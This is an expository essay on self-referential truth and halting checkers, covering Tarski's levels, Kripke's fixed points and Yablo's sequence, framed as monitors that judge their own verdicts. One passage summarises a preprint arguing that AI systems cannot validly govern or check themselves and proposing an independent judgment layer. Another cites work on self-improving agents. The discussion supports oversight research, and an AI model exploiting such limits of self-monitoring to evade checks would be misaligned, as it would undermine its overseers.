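# Controlled self-reference in logic as an alternative to strict levels of monitors

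## Why a monitor that judges itself runs into contradiction

The liar paradox is the contradiction that follows from a sentence stating that it is itself not true. Let L be the sentence "L is not true". If L is true, then what it states is the case, so L is not true. If L is not true, then what it states is the case, so L is true. Historians often credit Eubulides the Megarian with discovering the paradox in the fourth century BC, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008). In the twentieth century, logicians used the same reasoning to prove that certain languages cannot define their own truth and that certain programs cannot exist. Much later work examines how much self-judgement those proofs allow.

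Here, a monitor is any rule that issues verdicts, whether a truth predicate, a theory or a program. A truth predicate is a predicate T that applies to the names of a language's true sentences. For example, it holds of "snow is white" but not of "snow is green". A halting checker is a monitor that takes a program's text and an input and determines whether the program will eventually stop on that input or run forever.

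A monitor is self-including when the items it judges include its own verdicts. A truth predicate becomes self-including once the language it covers contains the word "true", because it must then also classify sentences such as "'Snow is white' is true". A halting checker becomes self-including once the programs it covers can run the checker and act on its answer. To judge such a program correctly, the checker has to account for how its own answer affects what the program does.

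The classical remedy, stratification, lets a monitor judge only items at levels below its own, as in the logician Alfred Tarski's hierarchy of languages. Whether this restriction is necessary depends on exactly what causes the contradiction.

### How self-reference arises

It is hard to avoid the contradiction by banning sentences that refer to themselves, because a sentence can come to be about itself by accident. Kripke's *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975), the paper that reopened the subject, gives an example. Jones says, "Most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false." Nixon says, "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true." Both are ordinary remarks, and in most circumstances anyone could check them by going through what the two men had said.

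Suppose, though, that Nixon's other assertions about Watergate are evenly split between true and false, and that Jones's remark is the only one he ever made about Watergate. If Jones is right that most of Nixon's assertions are false, then Nixon's remark about Jones must be false, which means Jones's only remark is false. If Jones is wrong, Nixon's remark must be true, which means Jones is right. This contradiction can arise without either man knowing.

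Kripke concluded that no test of a sentence's form or meaning can screen out all the paradoxical ones, because whether a sentence is paradoxical can depend on outside facts. In one of his examples, Bertrand Russell asked G. E. Moore whether he always told the truth, and took Moore's "no" for the only falsehood Moore had ever produced. If Russell was right about everything else Moore had said, the reply was paradoxical, which Russell failed to notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) gives a simpler example, due to Charles Parsons, in which someone writes "The only sentence on the blackboard in room 101 is not true" on a blackboard without realising that he is in room 101.

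One might hope that a purely mathematical language, with no blackboards in it, would be safe. Kurt Gödel showed that it is not. His method assigns every formula a number, its code, so that statements about numbers can double as statements about formulas. Write ⟨A⟩ for the code of the sentence A. The diagonal lemma then states that, in any theory S extending first-order arithmetic, for every formula φ(x) there is a sentence ψ such that S proves

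ψ ↔ φ⟨ψ⟩.

For any property that a formula φ expresses, some sentence ψ is provably equivalent to the claim that ψ itself has that property. To construct ψ, let d(n) be the code of the sentence that results from putting the number n into the formula whose code is n. Arithmetic can express d because this operation is mechanical. Let m be the code of the formula φ(d(x)), and let ψ be φ(d(m)). Putting m into the formula with code m gives ψ, so d(m) is the code of ψ, and ψ is provably equivalent to φ⟨ψ⟩. The sentence refers to itself through a description that arithmetic proves fits it, without using a word like "I" or "this". Kripke took this to settle that self-referential sentences are as legitimate as arithmetic.

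Programs have a counterpart in Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938, which Keller (2010), in *The Recursion Theorem*, sums up informally: a program can have access to its own code. For the exact statement, write {e}(x) for the output of the program with code e on input x. For every computable function f(e, x), possibly undefined for some inputs, there is a code z such that

{z}(x) = f(z, x) for every x.

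In other words, for any computable function f, there is a program with code z that computes f(z, x) on input x, so a program can use its own code as data. Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, reports that Kleene's original note proved this in two lines. The proof uses a computable function S that fixes the first input of a two-input program, so that {S(e, y)}(x) = {e}(y, x). Let e₀ be a code with {e₀}(t, x) = f(S(t, t), x), and let z be S(e₀, e₀). Then {z}(x) = {e₀}(e₀, x) = f(S(e₀, e₀), x) = f(z, x). The diagonal lemma uses the same construction, but with a formula instead of a program receiving its own code. One consequence of the theorem is that some machine, started on a blank tape, prints its own description.

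### The proof for sentences and the proof for programs

What should a truth predicate do? Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, set a minimum. "Snow is white" is true if, and only if, snow is white, and the same must go for every other sentence of the language. In symbols this is the T-schema:

T⟨A⟩ ↔ A, for every sentence A.

Tarski's undefinability theorem shows that a monitor that judges its own statements cannot consistently satisfy the T-schema, T⟨φ⟩ ↔ φ, for every sentence φ it judges. Any theory that extends first-order arithmetic and contains the T-schema for all its own sentences is inconsistent. Applying the diagonal lemma to the formula ¬T(x) gives a liar sentence λ for which the theory proves λ ↔ ¬T⟨λ⟩. The T-schema gives λ ↔ T⟨λ⟩, so the theory also proves T⟨λ⟩ ↔ ¬T⟨λ⟩, a contradiction.

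The result is called "undefinability" because it implies that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the codes of arithmetic's true sentences. If one did, every instance of the T-schema would hold for it, but the proof produces an instance that fails.

The version for programs uses a program that runs a checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Suppose a halting checker H always returns a correct answer. Consider a procedure that takes a code e and an input x, runs H on the pair (e, x), then loops forever if H returns "halts" and stops if H returns "does not halt". By the recursion theorem, there is a program z that carries out this procedure with its own code as e. Whichever answer H returns about z, z does the opposite, so no such checker exists. Keller builds the same kind of program against a monitor that predicts whether programs accept or reject their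 input. That program rejects exactly when the monitor predicts it will accept.

Strachey (1965) presented the argument in *An impossible program*, a letter to the editor of *The Computer Journal*. Several people disagreed with him in Volume 8 of the journal, according to the blogger egdaylight.

The two proofs have the same structure but different consequences. Any checker that someone actually writes is a definite program, so the z built against it either stops or does not, and the checker fails to determine which. No such fact settles the liar sentence, because the sentence concerns only its own truth. That is why the program version reads as a limit on what one can build, while the liar sentence has kept philosophers arguing over what truth is.

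### Four requirements that cannot hold together

Both proofs draw on the same four requirements.

1. **Scope.** The monitor's own verdicts are among the items it judges.
2. **Completeness.** Every item gets a yes or a no.
3. **Correctness.** The monitor answers yes when the item has the property in question and no when it lacks it.
4. **Fixed, classical answers.** The monitor gives the same answer however often anyone asks, and its answers obey classical logic.

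The argument uses each requirement. Without scope, the monitor would not have to judge the liar sentence or the program z. Completeness leaves only two cases, yes and no. Correctness rules out both through its two halves, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls capture (from A, infer that A is true) and release (from "A is true", infer A). Release rules out yes, and capture rules out no. The fourth requirement ensures that the checker gives z the same answer it gives everyone else, and that "yes if and only if no" is unacceptable.

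In classical logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction. For example, the sentence "Either this sentence is not true or 1 = 0" lets us prove that 1 = 0. If the sentence is not true, its first half holds, which makes it true. So it must be true, which means its first half is false and 1 = 0. The same argument works with any other claim in place of "1 = 0", so a classical theory with a full T-schema for its own sentences proves everything.

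Tarski divided the assumptions differently and found two essential. The first is that the language is "semantically closed", which means that it has names for its own sentences, contains the word "true" for them, and allows every instance of the T-schema to be asserted. The second is that the ordinary laws of logic hold. His own liar sentence, "The sentence printed in this paper on p. 347, l. 31, is not true", also relied on the empirical premise that it was printed on that line, but he noted that the paradox does not need such a premise. He would not consider changing logic, so he gave up semantically closed languages, which led to stratification.

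But Tarski's notion of semantic closure combines scope and correctness, and his version of ordinary logic assumes completeness. Treating scope, correctness, completeness and fixed answers as four separate requirements reveals more ways to avoid the contradiction. Kripke's theory keeps the monitor's verdicts in scope but gives up completeness, leaving some sentences without a truth value. Reflective oracles, which answer questions about machines that consult the same oracle, give up fixed answers and sometimes answer at random.

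A halting checker can avoid contradiction by giving up completeness. Suppose the checker H is correct whenever it answers but may run forever on hard cases. The program z starts by running H on z. If H never answers, z never gets past its first step, so z does not halt, and H has given no wrong answer.

Leaving an item undecided takes more care when the item is a sentence. If we declare the liar neither true nor false, "this sentence is false" no longer produces a contradiction, but "this sentence is not true" still does. A sentence that is neither true nor false is, on the usual understanding, not true, and that is what this second version says. Dropping the law that every sentence or its negation holds is not enough either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one can suppose that the liar is true, derive a contradiction, conclude that it is not true, and continue the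 argument without using that law. A theory with undecided sentences therefore has to specify how "not" applies to them.

### What a monitor might assert about itself

A remedy can be consistent but of little use, as when it avoids contradiction by preventing the monitor from referring to itself at all. Each remedy should therefore be judged by what it lets the monitor assert about its own verdicts, and five assertions make a fair test.

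The mildest case of self-judgment is an ordinary verdict on one of the monitor's own reports. Suppose the monitor has approved "snow is white" and is then asked to judge "'Snow is white' is true". This is not circular, because the second verdict depends on the first, and the first depends on the color of snow. A monitor that cannot give the second verdict is restricted far more than is needed to avoid the paradox.

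The soundness claim, the monitor's assertion that every verdict it issues is correct, is much more ambitious. For a theory, it takes the form "if I can prove A, then A", for every A. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, give a practical reason for wanting it. Their software agent rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the new version will do at least as well as a default policy. If the new version will also act on proofs, the agent needs to know that what its successor proves is true. If both use the same theory, the agent must therefore assert the soundness of its own theory. When A is the false statement 0 = 1, the soundness claim amounts to "I am consistent". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, and Löb's theorem strengthens this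 result.

Allowing undecided cases is not enough to make the soundness claim consistent. Richard Montague proved this in 1963 with a weaker monitor, K, which need not decide every sentence. K approves only truths, approves the theorems of arithmetic, approves whatever follows from things it approves, and approves each instance of its own soundness, "if K approves A, then A". Let λ be a sentence equivalent to "K does not approve λ". If K approved λ, then λ would be true, and K would not approve it. So K does not approve λ, and λ is therefore true. But this argument used only arithmetic, logic and K's soundness, all of which K approves, so K must also approve λ, which is a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the theorem as a generalisation of Tarski's, since any predicate that satisfies the T-schema also meets Montague's weaker conditions.

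It is hard for a monitor that leaves items undecided to report its own gaps. Such a report would be "I give no verdict on A" or, for a truth predicate, "A is not true, and neither is its negation". When the halting checker H runs forever on z, an onlooker can see that z never halts. If H reported this, z would receive the report and halt, making the report false. Kripke ran into the same difficulty. In his construction, a speaker learns to call a sentence true exactly when he would assert it, and not true exactly when he would deny it. Some sentences are never settled this way, but the speaker cannot express that by calling them "not true", because he has no grounds to deny them either.

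The fourth test is the liar sentence itself. It examines how the monitor fails to give a plain yes or no, and what it can do instead: give no answer, answer at random or perhaps give a probability.

The last test is the truth-teller, "This sentence is true". It produces no contradiction, since it can consistently be called either true or false. Nothing else determines its truth value, so Kripke describes any choice of value as arbitrary. The recursion theorem gives us a similar program, which uses a monitor to predict whether it will accept its input and then does whatever the monitor predicts. Either prediction would be correct. The equivalent for a monitor is an approval that rests only on itself, which a consistency check alone will not catch.

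## Strict levels: what they secure and what they forbid

Tarski kept classical logic and moved each language's truth predicate into a richer language. His hierarchy starts with a base language, L₀, which has no word for "true" but can describe its own sentences, for instance through Gödel's codes. The next language, L₁, contains all of L₀ plus a predicate T₁ that applies to the true sentences of L₀. L₂ contains all of L₁ plus a predicate T₂ for the true sentences of L₁, and so on without end. Each predicate Tₙ₊₁ satisfies the T-schema for every sentence of Lₙ, including those of all the lower languages. Logicians call the language under discussion the object language and the language used to discuss it the metalanguage.

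"Snow is white" is a sentence of L₀. The claim that it is true belongs to L₁, and the claim that the L₁ claim is true belongs to L₂. Even "It is true that it is true that 2 + 2 = 4", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the liar, needs two different truth predicates and is written T₂⟨T₁⟨2 + 2 = 4⟩⟩.

This hierarchy still contains sentences about themselves. Applying the diagonal lemma in L₁ to the formula ¬T₁(x) gives a sentence λ equivalent to ¬T₁⟨λ⟩. T₁ applies only to truths of L₀, and λ is not a sentence of L₀ because it contains T₁, so T₁ does not apply to λ. λ is therefore true, and T₂ applies to it. There is no contradiction, because T₁ and T₂ are different predicates. The hierarchy rules out a liar sentence whose truth predicate covers the sentence's own level. A truth-teller τ, equivalent to T₁⟨τ⟩, also has a definite truth value. It is false, because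 T₁ does not apply to it.

Kripke defended Tarski against critics who wrote as though the hierarchy prohibited self-reference. In his view there are only theorems about what a language can do if it keeps classical logic and defines all its predicates completely. Such a language can describe its own sentences and even define truth for some of them. In arithmetic, these include the statements that logicians call Σ₁, which assert that some number passes a mechanical test. "This program eventually halts" is one, since it asserts that the program stops after some number of steps. Confirming a Σ₁ statement also means finding a number that passes a mechanical test, so "this Σ₁ statement is true" is also Σ₁. Arithmetic therefore has a truth predicate for its own Σ₁ statements, and Kripke noted that one can use it to construct a truth-teller. The liar causes no contradiction, because "not true" takes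 it outside the Σ₁ class.

### Total, classical and safe verdicts

T₁, the hierarchy's truth predicate for L₀, either applies or fails to apply to each sentence of L₀. It is always correct, and the ordinary laws of logic hold throughout. Tarski also showed how to define such a predicate mathematically for a classical language whose variables range over a set, using the language's own predicates and set theory. In 1975 Kripke complained that the rival proposals, most of which left paradoxical sentences without a truth value, were almost always "mere suggestions, not genuine theories."

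The hierarchy also prevents paradox whatever the facts are. The blackboard sentence in room 101, for example, turned out to be about itself. If its "true" means true₁, the sentence belongs to L₁, so it is not true₁. It states exactly that, so it is true₂. Kripke calls a sentence risky if unlucky facts could make it paradoxical, and he accepted that fixed levels remove this risk completely.

Fixed levels also make it easy to say which cases a monitor can handle. Whether a sentence lies within the scope of T₁ depends only on which symbols it contains, so anyone can check by reading it. The halting checker that runs forever on hard cases, by contrast, cannot safely report which cases those are. Computability theory has a similar hierarchy for halting checkers, in which increasingly strong oracles each answer questions about programs at lower levels.

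### Dean and Nixon

Strict levels are hard to apply when people talk about each other's truthfulness. English has a single word "true", with no subscripts. A defender of the hierarchy can reply that speakers attach an unspoken subscript each time they use the word, and that the subscript rises as they reflect on what they have already said. Kripke thought people don't speak this way, because a speaker often has no way to know which subscript to use.

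Suppose someone says, "All of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false." Nixon may have said, "Haldeman told the truth when he said that Dean lied." H. R. Haldeman had been Nixon's chief of staff, and John Dean his White House counsel. If Dean talked only about plain facts, then Haldeman's charge against him needs "false₁", Nixon's endorsement of Haldeman needs "true₂", and the speaker needs "false₃". If Dean was talking about whether somebody else told the truth, all three subscripts go up. The speaker has to choose a subscript before finding out what Nixon said, and if it is too low, his statement won't cover all of Nixon's utterances. Kripke concluded that a statement should be able to "seek its own level", high enough to cover whatever Nixon turns out to have said.

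Always choosing an enormous subscript solves this only if the people under discussion do not do the same, as another of Kripke's cases shows. Dean says, "All of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false." Nixon says, "Everything Dean says about Watergate is false." Each man means to include the other's remark, but on fixed levels they cannot both succeed. If the remarks are at the same level, neither covers the other, and if one is higher, only that one covers the other.

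Yet the facts often settle both remarks. Suppose Dean has said at least one other thing about Watergate that is true. Then Nixon's remark is false, whatever we think of Dean's. If everything else Nixon said about Watergate was also false, Dean's remark is true. The other combinations work in a similar way, as long as the two men's other statements are themselves plainly true or false:

| Has Dean said anything else true about Watergate? | Has Nixon? | Dean's remark | Nixon's remark |
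|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True | False |
| No | Yes | False | True |
| Yes | Yes | False | False |
| No | No | Unsettled | Unsettled |

In the bottom row, each remark is true exactly when the other is false, but nothing determines which one is true, so the pair behaves like a truth-teller. The hierarchy is meant to prevent paradox, but it also rules out this exchange, which cannot produce one because no row contains a contradiction.

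The top two rows show why no choice of levels works. In the first row, we can call Dean's remark true only after finding Nixon's false, so we have to judge Nixon's at the earlier stage. In the second, the order is reversed. The order depends on what the men said on other occasions, but fixed levels settle it in advance.

This objection carries less weight for someone designing a formal language who can do without such exchanges. Tarski was inclined to set natural language aside. But the difficulty also arises outside English, whenever two monitors must each judge all of the other's reports.

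### Who judges the highest monitor

Anyone using L₂ can assert that T₁ never approves a false sentence of L₀. In general, the soundness of a lower level can be asserted at a higher one, just as a theory can prove the soundness of suitably weaker theories, but no level can be used to assert its own soundness. A finite hierarchy, the only kind people can build, has a highest monitor that no other monitor judges. Adding a level provides a judge for that monitor but leaves the new monitor without one. In an infinite hierarchy, every monitor is judged by some monitor above it, but no single monitor judges all the others.

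A claim about all the levels at once has no level of its own. Kripke considered the series "Snow is white", "'Snow is white' is true", and so on, with one more "is true" each time. Each sentence has a finite level. To assert that all of them are true, a speaker needs a language above every finite level, and then others above that one. Kripke found that defining these transfinite levels raised substantial technical problems that nobody had seriously investigated. If the theory of levels was supposed to include them, he wrote in 1975, one of its main defects was "simply the nonexistence of the theory". He had partial results of his own on extending the theory.

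Transfinite levels would still not allow a claim about the entire hierarchy. Suppose some language in the hierarchy had a predicate "true at some level" that covered every level, including its own. We could then recreate the liar paradox with a sentence μ equivalent to "μ is not true at any level". If μ were true at some level, what it states would hold, so it would not be true at any. If μ were true at no level, what it states would also hold, so it would be true in the language one level above it. Defenders of the hierarchy must therefore deny that such a predicate exists, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that explaining why is a problem for every hierarchical view. The explanation is awkward because defenders themselves want to make claims like "the verdicts at every level are correct".

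Someone might accept an unjudged monitor at the top on the grounds that a monitor's judgement of itself is worthless anyway. In *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, a preprint from the University of Edinburgh, Sawaf (2026) takes a similar position on AI companies and their systems. Sawaf defines governance as the exercise of authority, oversight and accountability, and argues that it is invalid when exercised reflexively, by an entity over itself. On this view, a soccer team that officiates its own match is not refereeing, and drivers who issue licences to themselves have no licences. Sawaf answers the objection that self-driving cars still drive by arguing that a car moves its passengers whoever steers, whereas refereeing, licensing and auditing require a judge whose authority does not come from the party being judged.

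Sawaf also questions the reliability of self-checking. When an AI system checks its own outputs, the check runs on the same substrate as the system, so it also goes wrong if the system drifts or an attacker compromises it. Sawaf accepts that self-evaluation can be reliable if the evaluator is plainly independent, like a thermostat measuring a room, or if its failures are independent of the system's, but argues that an AI system judging its behaviour by its own principles meets neither condition. Even a flawless internal check would not count as governance for Sawaf, because nobody outside could independently verify it. Sawaf proposes a separate judgment layer between the AI system and its users. This layer would monitor everything that passes in either direction, be accountable to someone other than the system's operator, and keep its decisions open to inspection.

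This argument is conceptual and institutional, and it does not depend on Tarski's theorem. The theorem does not support Sawaf's strongest claim either, since it rules out only a classical monitor that judges all its own statements correctly, not one that judges some of them correctly. The reliability argument is better, but it supports independence, which is different from stratification. Two auditors who use separate staff and separate methods can audit each other, and their failures may still be independent. Strict levels would forbid that arrangement for the same reason that they forbid the exchange between Dean and Nixon. A separate layer also does not remove the problem of the highest monitor. Sawaf requires that outsiders be able to check the layer's decisions, but leaves open which bodies should run it. If reflexive judgement is invalid, those bodies also need someone else to judge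 their judgement.

### A hierarchy with no lowest level

Stratification can also fail at the bottom of the hierarchy. A contradiction can arise even when every sentence obeys the rule that a monitor may judge only items below its own level, although that rule seems to exclude every circle, and so every paradox.

The philosopher Stephen Yablo, in *Paradox without Self-Reference*, a one-page note from 1993, described an infinite sequence of sentences S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on, in which each states that all the later ones are untrue:

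Sₙ: for all k > n, Sₖ is untrue.

Suppose some Sₙ is true. Then every later sentence is untrue, including Sₙ₊₁. But all the sentences after Sₙ₊₁ are also untrue, which is what Sₙ₊₁ states, so Sₙ₊₁ is true. This is a contradiction, so no sentence in the sequence is true. But then all the sentences after any given Sₙ are untrue, which makes Sₙ true after all. The example had already appeared in Yablo's 1985 article "Truth and Reflection", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Yablo Paradox*.

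Suppose there are languages L₀, L₋₁, L₋₂ and so on downwards forever, each with a truth predicate for all the languages below it. If S₁ is in L₋₁, S₂ is in L₋₂ and so on, each sentence is about the truth of sentences at lower levels only, and the contradiction still follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-reference concludes that levels alone are not enough. They must also be well-founded, which means that every descent through them eventually ends. Tarski's hierarchy meets this condition because its lowest language, L₀, has no truth predicate. A sequence like Yablo's that starts in L₅ of that hierarchy must therefore end within five steps.

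The contradiction depends on each sentence referring to infinitely many others. If each sentence referred to only finitely many later ones, any finite part of the sequence would contain sentences that refer to no others in that part, and we could assign truth values by starting with those and working back. By the compactness theorem of propositional logic, a set of sentences can all be true together if every finite part of it can, so this result extends to the whole sequence. Kripke had mentioned a more limited kind of descent in 1975, writing that standard theorems allow one to construct an endless descending chain of languages, each with a truth predicate for the next one down. He did not know whether ungrounded sentences could arise in such a chain.

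Yablo concluded that self-reference is neither necessary nor sufficient for a paradox like the liar. The philosopher Graham Priest replied in 1997 that Yablo's sequence is self-referential, and the dispute continues. The outcome matters little for stratification, because even if Priest is right and the sequence contains a hidden circle, checking that each sentence judges only lower ones does not reveal it. An endless chain of monitors, each reviewing only those beneath it, therefore does not prevent paradox, so the chain has to end in items that involve no verdicts.

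### Levels set by context

Tyler Burge gives the most developed defence of levels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that the level of the word "true" depends on the context in which someone uses it, so a sentence's form does not fix its level. Charles Parsons also used context to explain the liar paradox, though contextualists disagree about how context has its effect.

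Contextualists start from the way people reason about the liar. If the sentence "This sentence does not express a true proposition" is defective and expresses no proposition, then it does not express a true one. That is what it states, so it seems to express a true proposition. Contextualists treat both steps as sound and explain the change of verdict by a change of context, whereas most theories treat the second step as a new paradox to block. On Burge's view, the new context brings a new level. Let Lᵢ be the liar sentence as someone uses it at level i, so that it states ¬Tᵢ⟨Lᵢ⟩. At level i it has no settled status. Once we recognise this, we are speaking in a wider context with a higher level k, where we can correctly say that Lᵢ is true (Tₖ⟨Lᵢ⟩).

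Burge held that speakers and listeners set the level using the kind of reasoning that the philosopher Paul Grice described, in which people work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. They interpret "true" at a level that makes the conversation coherent. Someone who calls everything Nixon said false would not need to know the levels of Nixon's remarks in advance, because the level would adjust to them.

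This deals with the speaker's ignorance but not, by itself, with Dean and Nixon. Each of their remarks would have to be at a higher level than the other, which is impossible in any context. Burge and Parsons both briefly considered using Kripke's technique to let each predicate Tᵢ apply to some of the sentences that contain it. Dean's and Nixon's remarks could then be at the same level and still apply to each other. But Kripke's technique would then handle ordinary talk, and higher levels would be needed only for what it leaves unsettled, such as the liar.

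The contextual view faces other doubts. A hidden level would avoid the paradox, but that is not evidence that the English word "true" has one, and critics have questioned whether Gricean reasoning can set it. The phrase "true in some context" also raises the same problem for this view that "true at some level" raises for strict levels.

Kripke thought his own theory confirmed much of Parsons's paper. Parsons had hoped in a footnote for an account without explicit subscripts, and Kripke believed he had found one that still kept a notion of level. Fixed levels make remarks like Dean's and Nixon's safe by preventing them from finding their own level. But if we let such remarks find their own level, Kripke argued, we apparently have to accept risky sentences too, and unlucky facts could then leave an ordinary remark with no truth value.

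## Kripke's grounded truth, step by step

Kripke's theory has a single truth predicate that covers every sentence of its own language, and it assigns no levels in advance. The predicate starts by applying to nothing. It then grows in stages, each using the truth values from the stage before, until there is nothing left to add. A sentence's level is the number of the stage at which it first gets a truth value, so the level can depend on the facts. Some sentences, including the liar, never get a truth value.

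Kripke illustrates this with a learner who calls a sentence true exactly when he would assert it. The learner can immediately call "Snow is white" true, but he cannot yet evaluate the claim that the New York *Daily News* of October 7, 1971 printed at least one true sentence. If "Snow is white" appeared in the paper that day, he can infer the claim once he has called that sentence true, and then he can call the claim true as well.

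The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* credits two 1975 papers, one by Kripke and one by Robert Martin and Peter Woodruff, with the first systematic treatment of languages that contain their own truth predicates. Kripke did not know of the other paper when he did his work.

### A partial truth predicate

A classical predicate either applies or doesn't apply to each thing, but Kripke's predicate T can also be undefined. Its extension, E, is the set of sentences it applies to, and its antiextension, N, is the set of things it definitely does not apply to. Nothing belongs to both sets, and T is undefined for anything in neither. All the other predicates of the language remain classical.

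We then need rules for sentences whose parts may be undefined. Kripke used the strong three-valued rules of Stephen Kleene, who also proved the recursion theorem:

| φ | ψ | not φ | φ and ψ | φ or ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | False | True | True |
| True | Undefined | False | Undefined | True |
| True | False | False | False | True |
| Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |
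| Undefined | False | Undefined | False | Undefined |
| False | False | True | False | False |

"Every" works like a long "and", and "some" works like a long "or". One false instance makes an "every" sentence false, and one true instance makes a "some" sentence true, even if other instances are undefined. Likewise, "Snow is white, or this very sentence is false" is true because its first half is true.

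Kripke insisted that "undefined" is not a third truth value. A sentence without a truth value has failed to make a statement, just as a function can give no output for some numbers without introducing a new kind of number. He regarded the rules as conventions for handling such failures, not as changes to logic.

### From one stage to the next

The Kripke jump, J, is the operation that takes one interpretation of T to the next. Given a pair (E, N), we evaluate every sentence of the language by Kleene's rules, using E and N to interpret T. The new extension E′ contains the sentences that come out true. The new antiextension N′ contains those that come out false, along with everything that is not a sentence.

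A fixed point is a pair (E, N) that J leaves unchanged, so J(E, N) = (E, N). At a fixed point, T⟨φ⟩ is true when φ is true, false when φ is false and undefined when φ is undefined. T is then a truth predicate for the language that contains it.

To find a fixed point, Kripke began at stage 0 with both sets empty. "Snow is white" is true at stage 0 because it does not contain T. "'Snow is white' is true" becomes true at stage 1, and adding another "is true" gives a sentence that becomes true at stage 2.

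One interpretation extends another if it keeps every truth value the other assigns and possibly assigns more. This process works because J is monotone, meaning that if one interpretation extends another, J's output for the first extends its output for the second. Kleene's rules guarantee this because, as the table shows, a compound sentence with an undefined part has a truth value only if it would have the same value whether that part were true or false. Filling a gap can therefore give more sentences a truth value but cannot change a value already assigned.

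Stage 1 extends stage 0, because stage 0 contains no verdicts about truth. By monotonicity, stage 2 then extends stage 1, stage 3 extends stage 2, and so on, which means the predicate never loses a verdict it has gained.

The finite stages may not be enough. The claim that every sentence in the series "Snow is white", "'Snow is white' is true" and so on is true has no value at any finite stage, because some sentences in the series still have no value. Kripke therefore continued the stages into the infinite ordinals, which come after all the finite numbers. Stage ω, the first of these, collects all the truth values assigned at the finite stages, and the claim about the whole series is true there. Stage ω + 1 applies J again, and each later limit stage collects everything before it. Kripke's construction handles this claim by taking the union of sets that already exist, whereas Tarski's hierarchy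 needed a new language for it.

The process must end, because the language's sentences form a set and eventually no new ones would be left to settle. The stage at which J adds nothing is a fixed point. It is the least one, meaning that every other fixed point extends it. Let F be any fixed point. F extends stage 0, which is empty. If F extends some stage, then by monotonicity J(F), which equals F, extends the next stage. If F extends every stage before a limit, it also extends their union, which is the limit stage. So F extends every stage, including the last.

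In *Notes on the Mathematical Aspects of Kripke's Theory of Truth*, Fitting (1986) suspected that the mathematics had kept readers from appreciating the theory's philosophical virtues. He described the mathematics as simple, elegant, and standard in parts of mathematical logic and computer science.

### Grounded, ungrounded and paradoxical sentences

A sentence is grounded if it has a truth value in the least fixed point, and ungrounded otherwise. Before Kripke, philosophers had used groundedness informally, for sentences whose truth one can trace back to sentences that do not mention truth. Kripke's construction gave the concept an exact definition.

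Suppose a sentence S states that everything on a certain list is untrue, and the list contains three false sentences, of levels 2, 4 and 13. S can become true only after all three have become false, so it becomes true at level 14. If the level 2 sentence had been true, it would have been a counterexample, and S would have become false at level 3. If the only item on the list is S itself, S is a liar sentence and never gets a value.

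Other fixed points separate the liar from the truth-teller. Let τ be a truth-teller, and start with τ in the extension and everything else undefined. Applying J keeps τ true, because τ states only that τ is true, and repeated applications lead to a fixed point in which τ is true. Starting with τ in the antiextension leads to one in which τ is false. The liar λ doesn't keep its starting value. If λ starts in the extension, "λ is not true" comes out false, so the first application of J moves λ to the antiextension, and the reverse happens if λ starts in the antiextension. Kripke defined a paradoxical sentence as one that has no truth value in any fixed point, so the liar is paradoxical and the truth-teller is not.

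Between these two cases are ungrounded sentences that could have one truth value but not the other. One is γ, "This sentence is either true or not true", which Walsh (2024) calls the tautology-teller in *Modal Definability in Kripke's Theory of Truth*. Some fixed points make γ true and none make it false, but it has no value in the least fixed point because neither half has a value until γ does. The sentence "τ or not τ" has the same pattern of values, but making it true requires first choosing a value for τ arbitrarily.

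Kripke captured this difference by defining an intrinsic fixed point as one that never gives a sentence a value that conflicts with its value in any other fixed point. A sentence is intrinsic if some intrinsic fixed point gives it a value.

| Sentence | Value in the least fixed point | Value in other fixed points | Intrinsic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow is white | True | Always true | Yes |
| Tautology-teller γ | None | True in some, never false | Yes |
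| τ or not τ | None | True in some, never false | No |
| Truth-teller τ | None | True in some, false in others | No |
| Liar λ | None | None | No |

There is no largest fixed point, because some fixed points make τ true and others make it false, and no fixed point can extend both kinds. But there is a largest intrinsic fixed point, which Kripke described as the largest interpretation of "true" that involves no arbitrary choices.

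Walsh studied which of these ideas can be defined using "must", meaning in every fixed point, and "could", meaning in at least one. A grounded sentence must be true or must be false, while a paradoxical sentence could not be true and could not be false. Walsh proved that no definition of this kind picks out the intrinsic sentences. The table shows why: γ and "τ or not τ" have the same possible values, but only γ is intrinsic. The difference lies in the other verdicts that each depends on.

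Walsh also notes that there are infinitely many independent truth-tellers. For any finite number of them, each way of calling them true, false or neither occurs in some fixed point. Ten truth-tellers have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, such combinations, and nothing outside the sentences favours one over another. The least fixed point leaves all ten undefined.

### Two monitors that report on each other

Suppose two monitors, A and B, each issue two reports about possible leaks of documents P and Q.

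- A1: P leaked.
- A2: Everything B reports is false.
- B1: Q leaked.
- B2: At least one of A's reports is true.

Each monitor's second report covers both of the other's reports, so the two monitors judge each other, as Dean and Nixon did.

Suppose P leaked and Q did not. At stage 0, A1 is true and B1 is false, because neither mentions truth. A2 and B2 are undefined. At stage 1, T applies to A1, which is enough to make B2 true. A2 is still undefined because, although B1 is false, as A2 requires, B2 had no value at stage 0. At stage 2, A2 becomes false because B2 was true at stage 1. Every report now has a truth value, and further stages change nothing.

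The other cases work in the same way. In this table, the number after each truth value is the report's level:

| P leaked? | Q leaked? | A1 | B1 | A2 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True, 0 | False, 0 | False, 2 | True, 1 |
| Yes | Yes | True, 0 | True, 0 | False, 1 | True, 1 |
| No | Yes | False, 0 | True, 0 | False, 1 | False, 2 |
| No | No | False, 0 | False, 0 | None | None |

B2 gets its value before A2 in the first row and after it in the third. The construction doesn't require ranking the reports in advance, because each report gets its value as soon as the necessary facts are available.

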